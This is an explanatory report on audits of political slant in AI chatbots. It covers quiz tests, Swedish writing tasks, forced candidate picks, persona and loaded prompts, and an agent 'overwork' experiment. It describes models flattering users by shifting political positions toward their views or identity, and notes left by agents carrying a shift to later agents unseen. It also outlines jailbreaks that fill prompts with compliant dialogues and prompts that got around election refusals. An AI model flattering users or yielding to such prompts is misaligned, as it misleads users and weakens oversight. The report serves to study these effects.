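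Viktor gave 16 models the Political Compass 30 times each, then 30 more times with the statements reversed, and also tried shuffling the questions. Fifteen models stayed well inside the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Their positions varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points between runs, on a scale from -10 to 10. The reversed statements make it unlikely that the models were just agreeing with everything, but Röttger and colleagues' objection to forced answers still applies.

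Grok 4.5 was the exception. In half its runs, its answers supported free markets and the claim that taxes on the rich are too high. In the other half, they supported the opposite positions. The answers were consistent within each run, but their average across all runs was slightly left of centre on economics, which matched neither group.

Gemini Flash scored noticeably to the left of Claude Fable on this test, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most even-handed model in the Post's test. The Gemini models are different, but the tasks differ just as much, since only the Post's gave credit for explaining both sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes.

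A model's quiz score may also be a poor guide to how it behaves on other tasks. Sakhawat (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models political questionnaires and then had them detect political bias in texts. The models' positions on the questionnaires did not significantly predict their mistakes in detecting bias. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, but it gives little support for predicting one from the other.

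### Swedish writing tasks

For *IssueBench*, Röttger and others collected thousands of writing requests from real users to test models on tasks people actually give them. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media post. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition, which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 for six models.

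Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as wholly for the proposal, mostly for, balanced, mostly against, wholly against, or a refusal. The researchers converted the first five labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each model and issue. They compared the averages with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues. They had not finished checking the automatic labels by hand when they published.

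With neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok did so on nine and wrote mostly one-sided supporting texts on 50. When the researchers asked for a particular side, all six models usually argued it, averaging between 83% and 93% for supporting texts and at least 97% for opposing ones.

Every model was closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, but the margins were tiny. Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models can't be said to support any party and that they often end up near the middle.

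The middle position is weak evidence of centrist views, because a model with no political content could produce distances in the same range. Each party's position on an issue counts as ±1 or ±2, never zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score zero throughout, so it would lie between 1 and 2 points from every party. All 48 distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92.

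Models that agree with whatever is proposed would also tend to end up in the middle, because the proposals include both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax". With neutral prompts, none of the six models wrote mostly against the proposal on any of the 107 issues. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that support for the proposals is not the same as a political direction. Their example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which takes a side.

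The evidence on Grok is stronger, because it compares models that received the same prompts. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other five models averaged −0.03. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok averaged +1.92 and the others +0.79. Grok was also more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public, deporting foreigners for minor offences and imprisoning children. A tendency to agree with proposals can't explain this pattern, because Grok was also more conservative than the others on introducing a third legal gender, where the conservative answer is no.

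### Forced to pick a candidate

On 24 October, TechCrunch reported on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten.

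Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, analyzed Convovo's public data, in which each model answered three times for each of 479 races, for 1,437 answers per model. Both models were told not to refuse, but each did so more than a fifth of the time. GPT refused 313 times and chose a major-party candidate 1,111 times, of which 1,082 were Democrats. Grok refused 375 times and chose a major-party candidate 1,038 times, of which 952 were Republicans. As a share of all answers, GPT chose Democrats 75% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 66% of the time, which is still a very large split.

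GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so local opinion doesn't explain their picks. But Grok became more likely to pick the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal.

Web search seems to account for part of it. The prompt gave only the name of the race, and the models searched the web before answering. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT was also more likely to look up health care and abortion, while Grok's searches concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

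At TechCrunch's request, Parikh switched off search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked a Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to pick in five. Grok declined in 27 races and picked a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning the numbers it learned in training, while Grok's comes from its searches.

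The conclusion is reasonable for GPT but slightly too strong for Grok, whose Republican picks were replaced mostly by refusals. In a full run of this version, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. As 林 points out, the test both removed search and supplied names and parties. Seeing the names could have prompted the refusals. Grok also writes its own search queries, so a lean in the model could enter through them.

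OpenAI objected to Convovo's test, which used the developer interface, or API, through which outside software sends requests to a model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company intends ChatGPT to be objective by default, that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that "The API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". Convovo's results partly support this objection, because both companies' consumer apps refused the same question. Parikh replied that he had later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

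A developer interface can also add text to the tester's prompts. Every request Convovo sent to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that Convovo had not written and could not see. These may have contained instructions, in which case the test measured Grok with those instructions rather than the model alone.

A Princeton team tested the ChatGPT consumer app directly, a week after TechCrunch's story. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states put election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT use what it has retained from earlier conversations. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

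Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two contained an outright recommendation, which supports OpenAI's point about ordinary use. But memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on the judges' scale. The judges found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary.

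The published figures compare answers with and without memory, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers favour either party. A consumer app that refuses to name a candidate could still describe the candidates' health policies in a slanted way. Parikh makes the same argument about subtler questions, such as which election topics matter most. The concern is reasonable, but a forced-choice test can't confirm it.

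### One issue, several headlines

Results on the Swedish proposal for a third legal gender show how much the measured slant depends on the test format. Grok 4.3 was given 77 neutral writing tasks on the proposal. It wrote 12 texts mainly or wholly in favour, 25 balanced ones and 37 mainly or wholly against, and refused three times. Bruinsma and colleagues count a clear tendency only when at least half the answers fall into one of their categories. No category reached that threshold here, and even all the opposing texts combined made up only 48%. A newspaper could fairly report that Grok takes no clear side on gender law.

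Suppose another tester asks Grok the same question but accepts only yes or no, which rules out balanced texts and refusals. If the answers split as the one-sided texts did, 37 out of 49, or 76%, will be no. If Grok gives its more likely answer every time, all of them will be no. The tester would then report that Grok rejects a third legal gender, even though the model had not changed.

A forced choice can make a model with a modest preference pick the same side almost every time. This helps explain why GPT was balanced on most issues in Swedish essays but picked Democrats 97% of the time in Convovo's test. The two tests used different versions of GPT, but a single model with a mild, steady preference could easily produce both results. Like a stance score, the 97% measures how consistently GPT picked a side, not how far left it is.

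Which model counts as more left-leaning also depends on the country. In the United States, opposing a third legal gender would count as right-wing. In Sweden, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party fully support having one, but the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, oppose it as firmly as the Moderates and the nationalist Sweden Democrats do. Grok's average of −0.46 on this issue is closer to the Social Democrats' position than the other models' +0.83, so a tester who measured slant by distance from that party would have to call Grok the more left-leaning model.

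Differences between countries may also help explain why the Swedish study found models in the middle. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, every model in the comparable American test was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics is generally further left than American politics, for example on taxes and welfare.

### Grok from one audit to the next

Grok has the widest range of results of any model in these audits.

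| Audit | Version | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025 | Grok Beta | Policy texts, commentary and quizzes | Second least slanted of 20 models |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, May 2025 | Several xAI models | Answers judged by readers | xAI second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| The Washington Post, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 30-word answers | 12 left only, 10 right only, 8 both |
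| Antipov, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Political Compass | Economically left in half the runs, right in the other half |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, September 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Swedish writing tasks | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Naming a candidate, with web search | Republican in 92% of picks |

The table doesn't show Grok moving steadily to the right. xAI did change Grok, and Brookings, comparing seven chatbots, found it the only one that had evolved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, whereas Rozado had found in *New results of state of the art LLMs* that Grok 3 was the closest to the centre on four orientation tests.

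Format must explain some of the differences, because two of the audits tested the same model, Grok 4.3. It gave mixed answers to short questions in English, but in longer Swedish texts it was well to the right of its competitors on certain issues. Because the two audits differed in language, length and topics all at once, the effect of each is unclear. Measuring how far Grok has moved would require giving the old and new versions the same questions in the same format, with the same access to the web.

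## How prompts draw extreme positions from almost any model

Changing the prompt can move a model's political answers much further than switching to another company's model. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on a 70-item political quiz under 13 system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others told the model it was a character with political convictions, ranging from moderate to radical. The choice of prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. When the character was a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft, the models averaged about 8 points from the left end of a 100-point economic scale.

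Those percentages depend partly on the characters, because the researchers chose them to cover the whole political range. Sakhawat's audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaires, and the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation. The two results are compatible because models differ fairly reliably when they aren't prompted toward a position, but those differences are small compared with the shifts that deliberate prompting can produce.

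The quiz also accepted only five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It shows that the models will select a revolutionary's answers, but not that they would write revolutionary arguments of their own. The models weren't answering only because they couldn't refuse, though. When the researchers explicitly allowed refusals in a smaller test, the models refused just 1.19% of the time.

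### One model, many authors

Prompts can draw extreme positions from almost any model because of what fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place. It makes the model much more likely to answer a user's question as a cautious assistant than as any other character, but it doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining about Marxist pamphleteers, free-market bloggers and other kinds of writers.

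A simple equation describes the result:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) × P(answer | persona, prompt)

The sum runs over all the personas the model could adopt. The first factor, a persona's weight, is how likely the model is to adopt that persona given the prompt. The second is how likely the persona is to give the answer in question.

Suppose there are only two personas, and the radical claim is that workers should seize all large companies. The cautious assistant endorses it in 2% of replies and an activist endorses it in 90%. If the prompt gives no political cue, the activist might have a weight of 2%. The chance of an endorsement is then

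0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.038

or about 4%. If a different prompt raises the activist's weight to 80%, the chance becomes

0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.724

or about 72%. Neither persona has changed its views. Only the weights have changed.

It takes a strong cue to shift the weights that far. The odds on the activist went from 2:98 to 80:20, a 196-fold increase, so by Bayes' rule the new wording must be 196 times as likely to come before an activist's reply as before the assistant's. A sentence that assigns the role outright could easily do that. Five weaker hints could too, if each independently tripled the odds, because 3^5 is 243.

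The equation is a simplification, since a real model has no tidy list of characters. Someone who sees only the answers also can't tell which factor changed. Endorsements would also reach 72% if the activist's weight stayed at 2% and the assistant itself began endorsing the claim in 72% of replies, perhaps to please the user.

### Anthropic's persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning selects the Assistant from the characters a model learned in pretraining. Under this model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, making personas that would have given that reply more likely and the others less likely. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the context of a conversation can shift it again. For example, some people get around a model's refusals by filling the prompt with dialogues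 in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On this account, the dialogues work because they are overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

The account explains why a model that picks up one trait can take on a whole character. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic bird names and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. They also cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity running from assistant-like characters to very different ones. The direction existed before fine-tuning, and certain conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the models away from the assistant end.

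Models also tend to pair economic views with particular social views. In the experiment by Bućan and colleagues, prompts about economics alone also moved the models' social views. The answers clustered around two combinations, left-wing with progressive and right-wing with traditional, and rarely reached the other two even when prompts asked for them. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, an authoritarian-left persona failed to make most of the eight models more authoritarian. Writers with that mix of views may be rarer in the training text. But that study used the Political Compass, which includes questions about religious schooling and sexual morality, and a strict communist needn't answer those as a strict conservative would. The quiz may therefore be a poor test of whether a model can play a Stalinist.

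Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their own experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model completed the user's sentence with the side of the coin that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two sides close to equal odds. Because the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, fine-tuning seems to have done more than determine who speaks in the Assistant's turn. The account may also become less accurate as developers put more computing power into the later stages of training.

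Five of the seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested gave less left-wing economic answers when playing the most radical left-wing character than when playing the intermediate one. This result is also hard to explain with a simple theory of imitation. They suggest that safety training may weaken the effect of the most extreme instructions, or that the models had reached the limit of what they learned. The quiz could also be responsible. A revolutionary might reject a proposal to regulate companies because it leaves them in private hands, and lose left-wing points as a result.

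### Which roles move a model, and how far

The largest test of assigned roles used 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, or personas, such as a historian from Ankara and an athletics coach from Sri Lanka. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open models, which anyone can download and run, take the Political Compass test as each persona. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but the personas shifted them in fairly predictable directions. Personas connected with history landed further left than average, and those connected with business landed further right, especially on economics. Personas connected with politics were over-represented at both the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian edges of the chart.

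Nobody had added a political label to these descriptions, though some already contained one. The history group, for instance, included people interested in labour history and revolutionary movements. So the result doesn't show that the word "historian" alone makes a model more left-wing.

Larger models covered more of the chart. The four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), covered between 14% and 35%, while the three large ones, with at least 70 billion, covered between 37% and 49%. Llama 3.1's coverage of the authoritarian-left quarter rose from 12% in the small version to 38% in the large one. A model that is better at imitating many kinds of author should have a wider range, but developers may also fine-tune their large and small models differently, so size might not be the whole cause.

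The researchers then added an explicit label to every description, either left-libertarian or right-authoritarian. The table gives the average shift for four of the models. Both axes run from −10 to 10, and negative numbers mean a shift to the left or towards the libertarian end.

| Model | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social |
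|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction, usually further than the left-libertarian label did. But the left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. In American English, "libertarian" often means a supporter of free markets, and the small models may have given that word more weight than "left".

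Bućan and colleagues measured both how far the models moved and where they ended up. The most extreme right-wing economic character moved them 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. The models started on the left, so they had further to move to the right, and the larger shift does not show that they take on right-wing characters more readily. They finished closer to the left end of the economic scale under the left-wing character (8 points away) than to the right end under the right-wing character (11 points away).

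### Loaded questions and forced answers

A prompt can also shift a model's position without assigning it a role. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on pairs of questions, one worded in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the vocabulary moved answers toward the side whose terms were used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 17% of pairs for the seven open models and 4% for the three closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 21% of pairs in the multiple-choice version, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

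Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect. For example, a question about immigration might begin by mentioning either the pressure on public services or the benefits for economic growth. Answers to such opposing versions differed by 1.14 points. Part of that gap may not reflect a change of position, since it is reasonable for an answer to discuss what the question mentioned.

Forced choice works differently, because it can produce a radical answer without making a radical persona more likely. Suppose the cautious assistant endorses the seizure of companies in 2% of replies, rejects it in 2%, and sets out both sides in the other 96%. If the prompt forbids two-sided answers, and endorsements and rejections stay equally common, half the replies will endorse the seizure. People who want a startling screenshot can combine forced choice with an assigned role or a loaded premise,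 and the effects may add up.

### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes this to preference training, in which the people who rank a model's answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. Even if raters choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time, the usual reward formula scores it half a point higher. Training then favours agreement wherever the reward model has learned to recognise it, including on political questions that no rater saw.

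Models can respond to a user's stated opinion or to what they infer from the user's identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested these two effects separately on 13 models. They asked the models to comment on 450 invented news items, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts described the user as belonging to a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a personal argument for one side without saying who the user was. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the replies from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

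The models that responded most to a user's stated opinions tended to respond least to the user's political identity, and vice versa. Replies from Llama 3.3 70B differed by 10.3 points between left-wing and right-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 between left-wing and right-wing identities. Kimi K2.5's replies differed by 15.8 points between identities and by 5.2 points between opinions, but on opinions it moved away from the user, leaning left when the user argued for the right. A tester who tried only stated opinions would have concluded that Kimi doesn't flatter its users. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi's reply moved 6.9 points to the right, matching the conservative stereotype rather than the user's stated opinion.

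Replies adapted to the user's identity were also harder to spot. The judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt gave no cue, compared with 38% when the user stated an opinion but 30% when the prompt gave the user's identity. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 replies.

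A user's stated politics shifts a model's positions much more than other personal details do. In *Framing the Narrative*, describing the user as liberal instead of conservative shifted Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.61 points on the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna by 0.68, and Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, by 1.48. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects.

Fu and colleagues tested whether an operator could prevent this by giving the model a firm political character. Across five models, the assigned character changed the model's position but made almost no difference to how far the user could then move it.

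All of these experiments used single exchanges. Long conversations could have larger effects, because every reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Once a model has agreed that some companies exploit their workers, a slightly stronger claim fits better with what it has already said. For this reason, Fu and colleagues suspect that their results understate what happens in real use. There is less direct evidence on political pressure over many turns than on roles. Nonpolitical context can also have an effect, since researchers have moved AI agents towards radical views by giving them tedious work.

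### What personal history does in ordinary use

The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of 160 ChatGPT users tested conditions closer to everyday use. Participants asked every question twice in each memory setting, which showed how much answers vary by chance. The difference between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. With memory, answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations.

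Both effects are small. On the judges' seven-point scale, 0.12 standard deviations is about a tenth of a point, the average change if one answer in ten moved by one point and the rest stayed the same.

Individual answers sometimes changed far more. With memory off, the judges rated the answer to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy 0. With memory on, the answer scored −3, the most pro-Democratic rating possible, and recommended the party's Senate candidate. People would share the second answer rather than the first. Both of the audit's outright recommendations came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. If memory made no difference, both would still occur with memory on one time in four.

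The average may be small because a conversation history is a much weaker cue than an instruction to play a revolutionary or a profile that spells out the user's ideology. It is less likely that models can't tell what their users think. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had models guess people's political views from their past conversations, and people tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate. The Princeton questions were also about candidates, tariffs and local news, so they provide little evidence of how a model would answer a committed communist with a long history of political conversations who asked about the abolition of capitalism.

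### How to judge a screenshot

When a screenshot shows a chatbot calling for workers to seize all large companies, the first step is to recover all the earlier messages, the user's custom instructions, the model version, and the memory and web search settings. The operator's system prompt is usually unavailable, which matters because it can change a chatbot's politics for every user at once, as xAI's changes to Grok's instructions have done. If whoever posted the screenshot won't share the earlier messages, the screenshot can't count as evidence of a default slant.

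The next step is to repeat the conversation in new chats with memory off, perhaps 50 times, and count the endorsements. Even if there are none, the screenshot may be real, because an answer that appears 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 50 tries.

The tester then removes the cue and asks the question again. If there are several possible cues, such as a role, a loaded premise and a ban on two-sided answers, the tester removes them one at a time to see which mattered.

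The last step is the mirror-image check. The tester keeps the structure of the original prompt but points it towards the far right, and also runs that version without its cue. The results might look like this:

| 50 runs of each version | Endorses the far-left claim | Endorses the far-right claim |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 36 | 20 |
| Without the cue | 2 | 1 |

In this invented case, the cue produced nearly all the radical answers. The bottom row shows no clear difference between the two sides, so the screenshot is poor evidence that the model defaults to the far left. The top row shows a difference of 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so under these prompts the model was easier to push to the far left than to the far right.

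That difference wouldn't establish that the model favours the far left, because the two prompts may differ in more than political direction. The far left's central demand is economic, while the far right is usually defined by its views on nation, ethnicity and authority. A far-right prompt is therefore more likely to trigger a model's rules against hateful content. The tester can check this by counting refusals separately from disagreements, and by adding an opposing demand on the original topic, such as abolishing all public ownership. If the model endorses that as readily as expropriation but refuses the ethnic nationalist prompt, its rules on hateful content explain the difference better than a preference for the left does.

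The model's starting point also affects how the results look. Suppose a model scores 65 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), and a left-wing prompt moves it to 95 while a right-wing prompt moves it to 10. A tester who reports only movement will conclude that the model is easier to push right, because it moved 55 points right and only 30 points left. A tester who reports only the final scores will conclude that it is easier to push left, because it finished 5 points from the left end and 10 points from the right end. Reporting all three scores avoids this problem.

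Published tests don't show a consistent general direction either. Role labels moved most models further to the right, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that Törnberg and Schimmel found models accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones. But in *Framing the Narrative*, loaded terms and premises moved answers 0.74 points in the direction that liberal users also moved them, and only 0.23 points in the other direction. A single pair of mirrored prompts therefore can't show which way a model moves more easily in general.

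If a left-wing prompt and its right-wing counterpart draw equally extreme answers, the same method could have produced an equally alarming far-right screenshot. That would be a good reply to someone who presents the original screenshot as proof that the chatbot is communist, but it wouldn't show that the model is neutral. A model that plays either extremist on request may still recommend nationalisation when someone simply asks who should run the railways.

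## How working conditions shifted AI agents toward radical views

Researchers have also shifted models' political answers without putting any politics in the instructions. In February 2026, Imas, Hall and Nguyen reported in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that AI agents expressed less faith in the social system after a manager kept rejecting their work.

The idea came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that some critics dismissed as a hoax. In *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports for Fortune that a few agents there wrote about Marxism and other agents upvoted them heavily. The usual explanation was that the models had learned from left-leaning academic writing. Jeremy Nguyen suspected that the agents' situation mattered too, because they did a lot of work and got none of the reward.

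### Six rejections and a survey

Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told it that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team, and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things:

- For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected perfectly adequate summaries five or six times, saying only that the work "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
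- After the task, the agents learned how the team had divided its credits. The split was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or tilted towards a system that a human operated.
- Half the agents had a respectful manager and half had a curt one.
- Half received a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced". The others heard nothing about consequences.

The four factors make 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team ran 3,680 sessions, or 115 per combination if it spread them evenly. Because the factors varied independently, some agents whose work was rejected had polite managers and others had curt ones, so the researchers could separate the effect of rejection from that of rudeness.

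Each agent then answered a survey, rating its agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

Having their work rejected led agents to rate the system as less legitimate. The effect appeared on every item in that part of the survey and was largest for "Society needs radical restructuring". Pay and the manager's manner made little difference, though Nguyen had expected unequal pay to matter.

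Only Sonnet also moved on other topics. After its work was rejected, it became more supportive of redistribution, unions and fair treatment of models by AI companies, and more critical of inequality. Sonnet's answers were the least progressive of the three to begin with, so it may have had more room to move left. It may also be more responsive to what happens earlier in a conversation.

"Overwork" describes only part of what the researchers changed. Agents whose work was rejected went through more rounds, but they also received vaguer feedback and unfair verdicts. The experiment can't show whether the repetition or the arbitrariness shifted their views.

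In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Andrew Hall describes the agents in the easy condition as "lavished with more praise and better feedback", so that condition wasn't neutral either. Some of the gap between conditions could therefore come from pleasant work raising agents' faith in the system.

The large number of sessions makes the result unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show how widely the result applies. All the agents did the same kind of job, and the manager rejected their work in the same kind of way.

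### How large the shift was

The researchers put the raw shift at roughly 2% to 5% of the scale. A scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so this is about 0.12 to 0.30 points. On a single question, the average would shift by 0.30 if 30 out of 100 agents moved one step, for instance from 4 to 5, and the other 70 didn't move.

For Sonnet they also report a standardised effect of −0.6, which researchers commonly class as medium to large. The measure is Cohen's d:

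d = (average after rejected work − average after easy work) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between sessions under the same conditions. If Sonnet's raw shift was at the top of the reported range, the standard deviation was 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5 points. If it was at the bottom, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Either way, Sonnet's scores hardly varied between sessions, so even a small shift produces a noticeable effect size. In a survey of people whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift of 0.30 would give an effect size of 0.2.

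The two figures are compatible, but they measure different things. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.6 means that a randomly chosen agent with rejected work would show less faith in the system than a randomly chosen agent with easy work about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measures how easily someone could tell the groups apart, but not how radical either group was. The raw shift is the better guide to that, and it is small.

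The headlines gave a different impression. Fortune's was that AI "turns Marxist rebel", and Gizmodo's, *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose*, borrowed from the *Communist Manifesto*. Lichtenberg wrote that the models "strongly endorsed" the statement about radical restructuring, but the researchers claimed only that the models endorsed it *more* strongly after rejected work than after easy work. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 would fit that description, and 3.3 is still on the disagreeing side of the scale. Gizmodo wrote that the agents worked "for hours on end", while the researchers describe five or six rounds of revision.

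"Marxist" is also probably the wrong word. Many libertarians and far-right nationalists think society needs radical restructuring. The only clearly left-wing shift was in Sonnet's views on redistribution, inequality and unions, and the mainstream left holds the same views. The survey did not cover private ownership of companies, the issue that best separates the far left from social democrats.

The researchers are partly to blame for the headlines. They write that agents under arbitrary management produce what looks "remarkably like class consciousness", including support for collective organisation and scepticism about merit. But only Sonnet became more favourable to unions, and meritocracy isn't among the shifts they list. They also report that "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words most typical of agents whose work was rejected. But a rare word could top such a list if, for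 example, it appeared in 3% of one group's texts and none of the other's.

### Notes left for later agents

A model normally starts each session with no record of the last one, so a shift like this should disappear when the session ends. But many agents write notes, often called skills files, that later agents read before starting work. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers tested whether such notes could pass the shift on to later agents.

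Agents first worked under the original conditions. Each then wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself "working in a different setting", covering the most important things it had noticed or learned. New agents received these notes and did only easy work. On average, those with notes from agents whose work had been rejected gave more radical answers, although nobody had rejected the new agents' own summaries.

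The notes rarely mentioned politics, but nearly all described the working conditions. In one, a Gemini agent told its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Nguyen loosely compared the result to "intergenerational trauma". More plainly, the note was part of the new agent's prompt, and a complaint about an unfair manager is a cue like any other. The model itself had not changed, and an agent that never received the note would not have shown the shift.

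The wording of the instruction may have helped the notes carry the shift. Tips about the rubric are of little use to someone in a different setting, so the agents had reason to write about general impressions. An ordinary skills file would mostly record how to do the job, and might carry less of the shift. The researchers call the follow-up preliminary. Even if the agents in all 320 sessions had read notes, split evenly between the two kinds, the margin of error would have been about 0.2 standard deviations.

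Still, the follow-up suggests that someone auditing an agent could check the system prompt and the user's messages, find no political cue in either, and miss a resentful note that another agent wrote the week before.

### Three readings of the result

The researchers think the agents were "roleplaying". This fits the persona account, in which rejected work makes a frustrated worker's voice more likely, and frustrated workers often blame the system. Hall attributes this link to Reddit, where complaints about tedious jobs often come with attacks on capitalism. He told Gilson that the experiment caused agents to adopt the persona of a typical Reddit user. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment varied the working conditions and not the training data. Alex Imas was more careful and told Lichtenberg that nobody can tell whether Reddit or a textbook on the revolutions of 1848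 is responsible.

The results on pay don't fit this reading well. Stories about exploited workers are full of unfair wages and rude bosses, so both should have shifted the agents' views too. The amount of text may explain the difference, since the rejections ran through five or six rounds of the conversation, while the agents learned about pay only after the task was over.

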